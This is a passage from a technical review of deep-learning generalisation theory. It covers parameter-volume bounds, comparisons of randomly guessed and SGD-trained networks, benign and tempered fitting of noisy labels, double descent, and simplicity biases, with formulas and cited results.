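A function with true error above $\varepsilon$ gets $n$ independent examples right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Averaged over training sets, the networks that fit and have an error above $\varepsilon$ therefore make up at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of all weight settings. The networks that fit make up at least $p$, because the true function fits every training set. Dividing one by the other gives

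$$\Pr[\text{true error} > \varepsilon \mid \text{fits the training set}] \le \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p}$$

Suppose that only a fraction $p = 2^{-1000}$ of weight settings compute the true function, and that there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples. At $\varepsilon = 1.4$ per cent, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about $e^{-705}$ and $p$ is about $e^{-693}$. Their ratio bounds the probability that a randomly chosen network that fits the training data has an error above 1.4 per cent. That probability is therefore below one in 100,000, even though so few weight settings compute the true function.

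The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives an error of at most about $(\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, so $\ln(1/p)$ replaces the $\ln|H|$ of the finite-class bound. Here $\ln(1/p)$ is 693, whereas $\ln|H|$ for the small Inception could be as large as 36.6 million. Random guessing needs about $1/p$ attempts to find the true function, so in effect it chooses from about $1/p$ candidates, all drawn independently of the data.

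The argument assumes that the network can compute the true function and that $p$ is not too small. For the argument to guarantee the 14.25 per cent test error of the small Inception on CIFAR-10, $p$ would have to be at least about $2^{-11{,}000}$. Fixing about 350 weights of 32 bits each and leaving the others free gives a share of this size, but the argument gives no reason to think that such a compact classifier of photographs exists.

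The argument also assumes that training chooses among the networks that fit the training data roughly in proportion to their volume. This is its most disputed step. Chiang and colleagues note that their network could fit its training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. The bound implies that such solutions are rare, but an optimiser biased towards them could still find them.

With random labels there is no true function to learn, but the share of weight settings that fit the training set can replace $p$. There are $10^n$ ways to assign one of ten labels to each of $n$ images, and every weight setting produces exactly one of them, so the average labelling has a share of $10^{-n}$. At that share, the bound falls below 1 only when $\varepsilon$ is above 90 per cent, the error rate of guessing. The bound therefore guarantees nothing better than chance for random labels, which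 is consistent with the experiment. Unlike VC dimension, the share that fits also differs between the two runs of the random-label test, as Zhang and colleagues' first premise requires.

### Small networks inside large ones

The argument's conclusion depends on $p$ being large. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this in two-label problems where a narrow "teacher" network generates the labels. The learner, or "student", is a wider network of the same depth. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability.

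For one hidden layer without offsets, the proof is a matter of counting. Let the input have $d_0$ numbers, the teacher $d^*$ hidden units and the student $d$. The student computes the teacher's function if $d^*$ of its units copy the teacher's weights and all its other units have an output weight of zero. The input weights of those other units can then take any values. This fixes $d_0 d^* + d$ weights, so

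$$p \ge Q^{-(d_0 d^* + d)}$$

For a teacher with 5 hidden units and a student with 1,000, both taking 100 inputs, the construction fixes 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights. If each weight has 256 possible values (8 bits), $p$ is at least $2^{-12{,}000}$. With 60,000 training examples, the counting bound then limits the error to about 13 per cent. Counting every weight in the student would give a limit of almost 100 per cent.

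Buzaglo and colleagues extend this to deeper and convolutional networks. Extra width raises the limit slightly. If the student in the example has 2,000 units, the limit rises to 21 per cent. The theorem therefore helps to explain why a wide network need not overfit, but not why widening a network often improves it.

Real weights are not restricted to a short list of values, and with continuous weights the proof breaks down, because exact copies of the teacher have zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, repair it by also counting near-copies. They show that a small network's weights can all move slightly without changing its outputs much, and that this leaves a region of positive volume in the large network. Suppose a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ explains the data, and draw a fitting ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ at random, with weights in a bounded range. With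 high probability, its error is at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. In their regression setting, an error is a prediction that misses the true value by more than a set tolerance, and they derive similar rates for classification. The result holds for every small network that explains the data, so the smallest one sets the rate, even though nobody has to know what it is. For $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Even 300,000 is six times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, before constants and logarithms.

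Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt $m$ of the training labels by a bounded amount. The random network must fit these too, but its error against the true function is still at most of order $W(wD + m)d/n$. They prove this by adding units to the small network to produce a narrow spike at each corrupted point. The resulting network is still fairly small and fits all the labels, so the earlier argument applies to it.

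When a fixed share $q$ of the labels is wrong, the limit becomes roughly $Wq$ for suitably deep networks. At a width of 1,000, one wrong label in a thousand raises the limit to about 1, which makes it vacuous. The networks of Zhang and colleagues did far better than this limit guarantees, with much more label noise. The theorem therefore shows that randomly chosen networks that fit the training data can tolerate some label noise, but it doesn't explain how much real networks tolerate.

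### Which functions have large volume

The theorems describe networks that could be made smaller. To see which functions have large volumes in practice, Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network small enough that randomly chosen weights produced some functions repeatedly. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one output of 0 or 1. With 128 possible inputs, there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

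They drew up to $10^{10}$ random weight settings and counted how often each function came up. If all functions occupied equal volumes of weight space, hardly any would have appeared twice. Instead, the $r$th most common function had a frequency close to $1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, which gives the most common one about 1.1 per cent of all weight settings. This formula, extended to all the functions, implies volumes that differ by 39 orders of magnitude. The sample can cover only about ten of these, so most of the range is extrapolation.

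The common functions were simple in the sense that their lists of 128 outputs compress well. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a general result on maps with redundant inputs,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend only on the map. Simple functions can therefore have large volumes, while complicated ones cannot.

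For realistic data they used a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee on test error that depends on how much weight a prior, fixed before seeing the data, gives to the learned models. Their prior is parameter volume. If $P(S)$ is the share of weight settings that fit the training set $S$, and $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average true error of a random fitting network, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

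$$-\ln(1-\bar\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}$$

They trained networks on 10,000 images from each of three collections, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. These are the errors and bounds in per cent:

| Network | MNIST, error | MNIST, bound | Fashion-MNIST, error | Fashion-MNIST, bound | CIFAR-10, error | CIFAR-10, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
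| Convolutional | 2.3 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
| Fully connected | 3.1 | 16.9 | 7.0 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 51.8 |

The MNIST bounds are informative, which is unusual for networks of this kind, but the CIFAR-10 bounds are barely better than guessing or no better. The convolutional network's bounds imply a $P(S)$ of about $2^{-2{,}050}$ on MNIST and $2^{-9{,}550}$ on CIFAR-10. The average $P(S)$ over all two-class labellings of 10,000 images is $2^{-10{,}000}$. True labels on photographs therefore had a far larger volume than random ones, but not large enough for a useful guarantee. When Valle Pérez and colleagues corrupted more of the labels, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude and the bounds rose along with the measured errors.

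Shares this small can't be measured by sampling, so they calculated them with a formula for infinitely wide networks and a further approximation. The bounds also apply to trained networks only if SGD finds functions in proportion to their volume. To check this, they trained networks on the seven-input problem with two optimisers, Adam and a variant of SGD, and compared how often each function was found with its share of the volume of all functions that fit. The frequencies and volumes agreed closely, with some scatter. They could not include plain SGD because it never reached zero training error on this task.

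Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite a later, broader comparison across many datasets and architectures. It found that SGD chooses functions with roughly the same probabilities as Bayesian sampling, which here means drawing networks in proportion to their volume from those that fit the training data. But Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison relied on an approximation that requires infinite width.

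Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias to see whether generalisation suffered. In a ten-layer network with tanh units, which squash their input to between $-1$ and 1, larger random weights shift volume towards complicated functions. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 inputs in the seven-input problem and tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weight spread of 8 did significantly worse than those with a spread of 1 on simple targets, and both failed on complicated ones.

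Even the weaker bias, at a spread of 8, gave the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times the average volume. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$. At a spread of 1, the volume of each function falls at about the same rate as $K$ increases, so simple and complicated functions have similar total volumes. At a spread of 8, it falls more slowly, so the complicated functions have more total volume. The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, but it also changed where training started, and the scale of the starting weights can affect what SGD does.

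### Training by guessing

The most direct way to remove the optimiser is to guess the weights. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight of a LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, uniformly between $-1$ and 1, and redrew them all until the network classified every training image correctly. They used two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and between 2 and 32 training images. The training sets had to be tiny because random labelling gets all 32 images right only about once in 4 billion attempts.

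The guessed networks classified test images about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes to the best network so far. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's, but they say these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a search that moves step by step from a starting point does not evenly sample the networks that fit the training data.

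The comparison with guessing has a serious weakness. Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling each layer's weights, and they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without this matching. Most guessed networks have a high loss by this measure because they fit the images by only a small margin. If SGD reaches low losses that guessing rarely reaches, comparing at equal loss leaves out part of SGD's contribution.

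Peleg and Hein found a second problem, in the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7:

| Method | Average test accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 82.8 |
| SGD, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6 |
| SGD, standard starting weights | 96.3 |

When the initial weights are as large as those Chiang and colleagues used, the network's class scores are also large, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then vanish and SGD almost stops. With initial weights of a standard scale, SGD continues and reaches a larger margin. The scale doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a ReLU layer leaves the predictions unchanged. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and training improved almost all of them.

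Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using up to 32 training images. Widening it improved the networks trained by SGD, but guessed networks stayed about as accurate and a guess was about as likely to fit. The benefit of width therefore came from SGD. Adding layers made guessed networks worse and SGD's networks worse or no better, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, since deep networks do well with enough data.

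Theory confirms the result for width, at least in one model. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of several matrices has to reproduce the known entries of a table and predict the rest. The paper shows that guessing generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and is the first to prove that guessing can do worse than gradient descent. Guessing generalises better with more matrices in the product, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw with more layers. So the effect of depth on random networks that fit the training data appears to depend on the task.

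### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guessing weights at random is impractical for large networks, but one can estimate the volume around a trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure how far the weights can move in many random directions before the outputs change by more than a small amount. If $r(u)$ is that distance in direction $u$ and $N$ is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of $r(u)^N$. They weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights, which keeps it finite.

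The exponent makes the estimate fragile. With 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the network can move 1 per cent further counts about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. A random sample nearly always misses the directions that contribute most, so the estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling more often along directions that appear flat from Adam's running statistics, but they do not know how close the result is to the truth. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a chance of one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ of drawing nearly the same model at random. That is about 39 bits per weight, far too many for the compact functions on which the counting argument relies. However, the estimate covers only one neighbourhood, and other weight settings may compute the same function.

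Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy that was also trained to do badly on held-out images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume, is probably false. They find a narrower version reasonable, which applies only to which of several separate low-loss regions training reaches, not to where it ends up within that region.

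Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compared networks trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. A network trained on all of MNIST also fits any small subset of it, and it predicts new digits much better than a network trained on the subset alone. But the better network had far less volume when they measured volume by the loss on the subset. The same happened on CIFAR-10. So with little data, large volume goes with worse predictions. Adding data shrank nearly all the volumes, and the worse networks' volumes shrank faster. This fits the counting argument, in which $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ removes bad solutions only as $n$ grows.

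In two artificial tasks, Fan and colleagues found that the networks reached by training had smaller volumes than better networks trained on more data. They point out that the hypothesis could still be true, because many small regions can have a larger total volume than one large region. For the same reason, the small volume of a poisoned network does not show that bad solutions are rare overall.

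### An experiment that would separate the two views

What the hypothesis needs is the total volume of fitting networks at each level of test accuracy. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimate it for networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$. Their method is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate $g(A, Q)$ of the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. It accepts a move from $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$ with probability

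$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$$

and raises the estimate for wherever it ends up. Common combinations become less attractive and rare ones more so, until the walk visits all of them about equally often. At that point $g$ gives their relative volumes, including some that guessing would never find.

Pakman and colleagues applied this to three convolutional networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, trained on 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Almost all networks that fit the training images had close to the same test accuracy. Gradient training produced more accurate networks, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 images, found a large advantage for SGD. It would also explain why Yang and others, who used much larger training sets and a different sampling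 method, often found that random fitting networks were as good as carefully trained ones. In one of Yang's examples, however, the random networks were no longer as good when the network was wide enough.

A decisive experiment would extend this comparison to an ordinary convolutional network and thousands of photographs. It would sample networks that fit the training images, in proportion to their volume, and train others on the same images with well-tuned SGD. It should compare the average test accuracy of all the fitting networks in each group without matching them by loss, since reaching a low loss may be part of SGD's contribution. It should also vary the width and the amount of data. If the architecture is responsible, the two averages should converge at every width as data are added. A large difference should remain if the optimiser is responsible, and it should grow with width, as it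 did for Peleg and Hein. The random sample can't be produced by guessing, which would take about $2^{2{,}050}$ attempts at the volume implied by the bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues for 10,000 MNIST images.

The architecture and the optimiser may both contribute to generalisation. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to make a good one better, and the optimiser could matter mainly for the latter. On CIFAR-10, guessing the label gives 10 per cent accuracy, and the unregularised small Inception reached 86 per cent. If networks of the same design, chosen at random from those that fit the training data, scored 80 per cent, the architecture would explain most of the gain over guessing. If they scored 30 per cent, the optimiser would explain most of it. Dragutinović and colleagues' linear network generalised with SGD but not with simplified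 Muon, which shows that the optimiser can matter this much on an artificial task, but nobody has made the measurement for a network of Inception's size on photographs.

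## Fitting noisy labels without ruining test accuracy

The counting argument assumes that the network can compute the rule behind the labels. Real training sets also contain some wrong labels that follow no rule, and a network that interpolates, meaning it fits its training data perfectly, fits those too. Interpolation of noisy data is called benign when the model still predicts new data well. The older name is "benign overfitting", as in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019). Sterkenburg and colleagues avoid it because "overfitting" already implies poor predictions.

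### What counts as benign interpolation

If the images fully determine the labels, some classifier makes no errors on either the training images or new ones, so a perfect fit to clean data does not by itself suggest poor test accuracy. The original CIFAR-10 labels are probably close to this case. If the labels are purely random, no classifier can beat guessing on new examples, so fitting the training labels perfectly does not lower test accuracy.

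Benign interpolation requires signal and noise in the same training set, as when Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. Wilson uses "benign overfitting" more broadly, for a model that can fit noise but generalises well on structured data. Two separate training runs, one on noise and one on structured data, are enough to show this, whereas Bartlett, Long and colleagues require good predictions from a single run on noisy data.

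### A gap that more data cannot close

Suppose that a share $q$ of all labels, in the training set and in new data, is noise that no model can predict. Every classifier then has a true error of at least $q$. One that interpolates has a training error of zero, so

$$\text{gap} = \text{true error} - 0 \ge q$$

This holds for any amount of training data. The classical bounds on the gap between training and test error shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, so they cannot be valid for a method that keeps fitting the noise.

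On CIFAR-10, replacing 20 per cent of the labels with a uniformly random class makes about 18 per cent of them wrong. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, give the general rule. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is replaced and there are $k$ classes, a classifier with error $e$ on the original labels has an error of

$$\epsilon\,\frac{k-1}{k} + (1-\epsilon)\,e$$

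on the noisy ones. A perfect classifier of CIFAR-10 would therefore score 18 per cent, and one with a clean error of 14 per cent would score about 29. Experimenters usually corrupt only the training labels and test on clean ones. The floor of 18 per cent then disappears, and an interpolating network could in principle have a test error near zero.

Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous here. The inequality doesn't quite show that, since a guarantee of 25 per cent error would be useful when the best possible is 18 per cent. But it does require bounds to be precise. If 80 per cent of the labels in a ten-class problem are random, the best possible error is 72 per cent and guessing gives 90 per cent, so a bound a quarter above the best possible error guarantees nothing better than guessing. Belkin, Ma and Mandal knew of no complexity-based bound with constants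 that tight.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

A perfect fit fixes a function only at the training points. Elsewhere the function can follow the trend, departing from it in a narrow spike at each noisy point. One old smoothing method works this way. It predicts a weighted average of the training labels, with weights

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^d}$$

for inputs in $d$ dimensions. At a training point the weight is infinite, so the method reproduces that point's label exactly. A little further away, the combined weight of the other points is larger.

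Suppose 100 evenly spaced points on a line all have the label 0, except for one in the middle with the wrong label 1. The prediction is above one half only in an interval around the wrong point, about 22 per cent as wide as the spacing between points. With a million points, the interval is about 7 per cent as wide as the spacing, so the damage from the wrong label shrinks, but very slowly.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training point, also fits every training label. But it applies a wrong label to everything up to halfway to the next training point on either side, however close together the points are. If 10 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, the rule's error on clean labels stays near 10 per cent. A polynomial with one coefficient per training point also fits every label, but it can swing wildly between the points.

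*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon et al., 2022) classifies methods by how their error changes as the training set grows without limit. A benign method approaches the best possible error, as the weighted average does. A tempered method, such as the nearest-neighbour rule, approaches an error between the best possible and that of guessing. A catastrophic method ends up no better than guessing or, if it predicts numbers as the polynomial does, its error grows without limit.

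### Where a linear model can hide noise

Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when the least-norm solution of linear regression, which gradient descent reaches from zero weights, is benign. Inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along these directions, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the label noise. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise adds an expected squared error of

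$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{(\lambda_{k^*+1} + \lambda_{k^*+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k^*+1}^2 + \lambda_{k^*+2}^2 + \cdots}$$

Here $k^*$ is the number of strong directions, defined as the smallest $k$ for which the remaining variances sum to at least a constant times $n$ times the largest of them. $R$ is the effective number of weak directions, which equals their actual number if their variances are equal and is smaller otherwise.

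The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights from $n$ examples. The second is small only if the weak directions far outnumber the examples. Preserving the signal also requires the sum of all the variances to be small compared with $n\lambda_1$. Bartlett, Long and colleagues prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds, so a linear model without many weak directions can't interpolate noise benignly.

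Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the inputs have 10 directions with variance 1 and a million weak directions with variance 0.00001. Each input's weak part, meaning its component in the weak directions, has a squared length of about 10, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles. To fit an error $\varepsilon$ in one label, the solution adds about $\varepsilon/10$ times that input's weak part to the weights. This typically changes the prediction on a new input by only about $0.001\varepsilon$. Over 1,000 examples, these changes add $0.001\sigma^2$ to the variance of the prediction, which is the second term of the formula. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier fitted noise in much the same way.

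The result depends heavily on dimension. If the inputs have infinitely many dimensions and fixed variances, interpolation is benign only for a narrow range of decay rates, which includes variances proportional to $1/(k\ln^2(k+1))$ but not $1/k^{1.1}$. Interpolation is benign for far more patterns of variance if the dimension is finite and grows faster than the number of examples. The number of pixels in an image doesn't grow with the size of the dataset, so this second setting is a doubtful model of image data. Bartlett, Long and colleagues also say that their assumptions fail even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly.

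Later papers extend the theory to solutions that minimise other norms. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) derives similar conditions by applying uniform convergence only to models that interpolate, so the technique is still useful when the aim is not to prove that the gap between training and test error is zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives conditions for a family of norms that includes the max norm, which Adam can favour. It also shows that, even with the well-studied ℓ1 norm, interpolation can be benign for Gaussian data but not for other data, or the reverse. Proofs that assume Gaussian inputs may therefore be a poor guide to real data.

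### Image networks are tempered

Mallinar and colleagues merged the CIFAR-10 classes into animals and vehicles, flipped some of the training labels, and trained a wide residual network until it fitted every training label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. ResNets trained on the ten-class version behaved the same way.

In the classification experiments, test error seemed to approach a straight line with slope one, so each extra percentage point of flipped labels lowered test accuracy by about one point, much as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule. Nobody has explained this slope for deep networks. The experiments can only suggest that image networks are tempered, because the categories describe a limit of infinite data and the datasets were of moderate size.

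With early stopping at the best moment, networks trained on house-number photographs of the digits 0 and 1 approached zero test error as the data grew, even with many flipped labels, while networks trained until they interpolated did not. In an artificial regression task, a perceptron's test error was close to the best possible until its training error fell below the noise level. After that, the network could lower its training error only by fitting noise, and its test error rose.

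These networks therefore do not interpolate benignly in the strict sense, but they do in the looser sense that they still predict well when few labels are wrong. If the slope of one holds at low noise, having 1 per cent of labels wrong would lower accuracy by about one point. That would fit the earlier finding that early stopping brought no benefit on the original CIFAR-10 labels.

### Kernel machines under heavy noise

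Kernel machines, which are least-norm linear models on transformed inputs, also tolerate noisy labels. Belkin, Ma and Mandal trained them on six real and two artificial datasets. Interpolating classifiers, which fit the training data exactly, did as well or nearly as well as those stopped early. On an artificial problem where the best possible error was 15.9 per cent, the interpolating classifier stayed within 5 per cent of the best possible, even with extra label noise. On MNIST, its error closely followed the best possible error as the noise increased, and it still did well above chance with 80 per cent of the labels corrupted.

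These results are hard to explain by the norm of the solution. On an artificial dataset with well-separated classes, 1 per cent label noise made the norm more than ten times larger, but the test error stayed at about 1 per cent, the best possible. For Gaussian kernels, Belkin, Ma and Mandal prove that the norm of a classifier that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin grows at least as fast as $Ae^{Bn^{1/d}}$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Most bounds for kernel methods grow as a power of the norm, so they get worse without limit as data are added.

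They also ran the random-label test with two kernels. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak where two inputs coincide, and the Gaussian kernel is smooth. These are the numbers of passes needed to reach zero training error:

| Kernel | Labels | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | TIMIT (speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | True | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian | Random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian | True | 20 | 46 | 7 |
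| Gaussian | Random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

On MNIST, the Gaussian kernel took over 40 times as long to fit random labels as true ones, while the Laplacian kernel took less than twice as long. Yet the two kernels had very similar test accuracy, with or without label noise. How easily a kernel machine fits random labels is therefore a poor predictor of how well it generalises.

A calculation by Mallinar and colleagues, which relies on approximations from statistical physics, seems to contradict these near-optimal results. It predicts that a kernel whose eigenvalues (the counterparts of the variances $\lambda_i$) fall like $i^{-\alpha}$ ends with a squared error of $\alpha\sigma^2$, when the best possible is $\sigma^2$. For the Laplacian kernel, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so it is tempered, but only slightly worse than optimal in high dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any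 power, which makes it catastrophic. However, in their experiments with pure-noise labels, raising the input dimension increased the number of examples needed before the Gaussian kernel's error rose sharply. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so Belkin, Ma and Mandal may have had too few examples to see this rise.

### Double descent

Interpolation harms test accuracy most when a model is only just large enough to fit its data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted 10,000 MNIST images with a linear model on random features. As they added features, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing, and then fell below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent, and called the point where the model first fits all its training data the interpolation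 threshold. Wilson traces the effect back to work from 1989.

An exact formula for linear regression shows where the peak comes from. With $n$ examples and $p$ independent Gaussian features of equal variance, label noise adds an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1} \;\text{ if } p < n-1, \qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1} \;\text{ if } p > n+1$$

With 100 examples, label noise adds about $1\sigma^2$ to the test error with 50 features, $10\sigma^2$ with 90, $11\sigma^2$ with 110, $1\sigma^2$ with 200 and $0.1\sigma^2$ with 1,000. At the threshold of 100 features, only one solution fits, and it needs very large weights to pass through every noisy label. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit, and the least-norm rule selects one with smaller weights. When Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted ten points on a line, the scaled norm of the solution was about 695 with 40 features and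 159 with 4,000.

In the formula, the peak is proportional to the label noise. The MNIST model had a peak even without added noise, perhaps because whatever its features could not capture acted like noise.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues also found double descent in networks with one hidden layer. With 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or 50 hidden units. Below the threshold, training was sensitive to the starting weights, so they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one. Random starts gave a rougher curve, but the peak was still visible. The peak covers a narrow range of sizes, so an experiment can easily miss it. This may be why Neyshabur and colleagues saw test error only fall as they widened their networks.

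In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the finding to modern deep networks. They define the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error, and conjecture that test error peaks when this number is close to the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so test error can fall, rise and fall again within a single run. Adding data moves the peak towards larger networks, so a network that was past the peak may then be at it and do worse.

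Label noise matters a great deal in these experiments. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) reproduces a well-known set of curves from ResNet18s trained for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 15 per cent of the labels made wrong. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that adding label noise made the double descent peak stronger and moved it to a larger network size, as expected if wrong labels take more weights to fit. It also reports that some combinations of network and task have no peak.

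Regularisation can shrink or hide the double descent peak. A penalty on the weights prevents the very large weights needed at the interpolation threshold, and early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the noise. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent therefore has little practical relevance. Double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, perhaps because developers use early stopping and similar methods. The same paper says double descent prompted a useful re-examination of the theory.

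### Does a better measure of complexity restore the U?

Double descent appears when one plots test error against the number of parameters, which is a poor measure of complexity. Curth and colleagues (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that, for several of the methods Belkin, Hsu and colleagues studied, plotting test error against a better measure gives the classical U-shaped curve.

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues first enlarged the trees until they fitted the training data, then added more trees, and plotted both changes along one axis. A forest's prediction is a weighted sum of the $n$ training labels, and Curth and colleagues measure its effective number of parameters as $n$ times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new inputs. A fully grown tree that copies one training label gives it a weight of 1, so the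 tree has $n$ effective parameters. Averaging ten trees that copy ten different labels gives each label a weight of 0.1. The squared weights then add up to 0.1, so the forest has $n/10$ effective parameters. By this measure, adding trees makes the model simpler, and the second descent in test error goes back down the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve of error against complexity.

The measure describes the peak well, but it is close to a direct measure of overfitting. When multiplied by $\sigma^2/n$, it equals the variance that label noise adds to the predictions, so it is less surprising that test error rises and falls with it.

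Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that Curth and colleagues do not address deep learning. A deep network learns its features from the labels, so its predictions are not a weighted sum of labels with weights that depend only on the images. Wilson, who also reproduces double descent in a linear model, offers a related measure for deep networks, the effective dimensionality

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

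where the $\lambda_i$ are now the curvatures of the loss at the trained weights and $\alpha$ is a constant. It roughly counts the directions in which the loss curves sharply. For ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-100, it rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test loss. This is suggestive, but the measure has the same weakness as sharpness, since it changes when one rescales the layers of a ReLU network.

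## Simplicity, compression and whether generalisation needed rethinking

Effective dimensionality is part of Wilson's larger argument that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain the random-label results, but says other theory from the 1980s and 1990s already does. A model that can fit anything, including noise, but tends towards the simplest solution that fits will predict well whenever the data follow a simple pattern. Wilson calls this tendency a soft inductive bias. Unlike a smaller model class, it makes some solutions less likely without excluding any.

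### A polynomial and a Gaussian process

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of order 150, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x^j$, with a penalty that doubles with each power:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j 2^j w_j^2$$

Suppose the polynomial has only the terms $w_1x$ and $w_{10}x^{10}$ and must pass through the point (1, 1), so that $w_1 + w_{10} = 1$. The solution with the smallest total penalty has $w_1 = 0.998$ and $w_{10} = 0.002$, which is almost a straight line and predicts 0.499 at $x = 0.5$. With equal penalties, both weights would be 0.5 and the prediction would be 0.25. The model still uses the high powers when the low ones can't fit the data. In Wilson's plots, the full polynomial follows smooth curves reasonably well and also passes through points of pure noise.

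Wilson also compared polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalised polynomial of order 15, on data from three functions. With 10 to 100 training points, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two.

The second example uses a Gaussian process to reproduce the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly corrupted labels. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. With a Gaussian kernel, similar images tend to get similar outputs, so smooth functions are more probable than jagged ones, but the model can still fit any labelling. The model fitted the training set without errors no matter how many labels the experimenters corrupted, and its test accuracy fell steadily as they corrupted more.

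Its marginal likelihood fell too. This is the probability that the model gives the training labels before it has seen them,

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid f)\,p(f)\,df$$

and it corresponds to the share of weight settings that fit a training set. A residual network showed the same decline.

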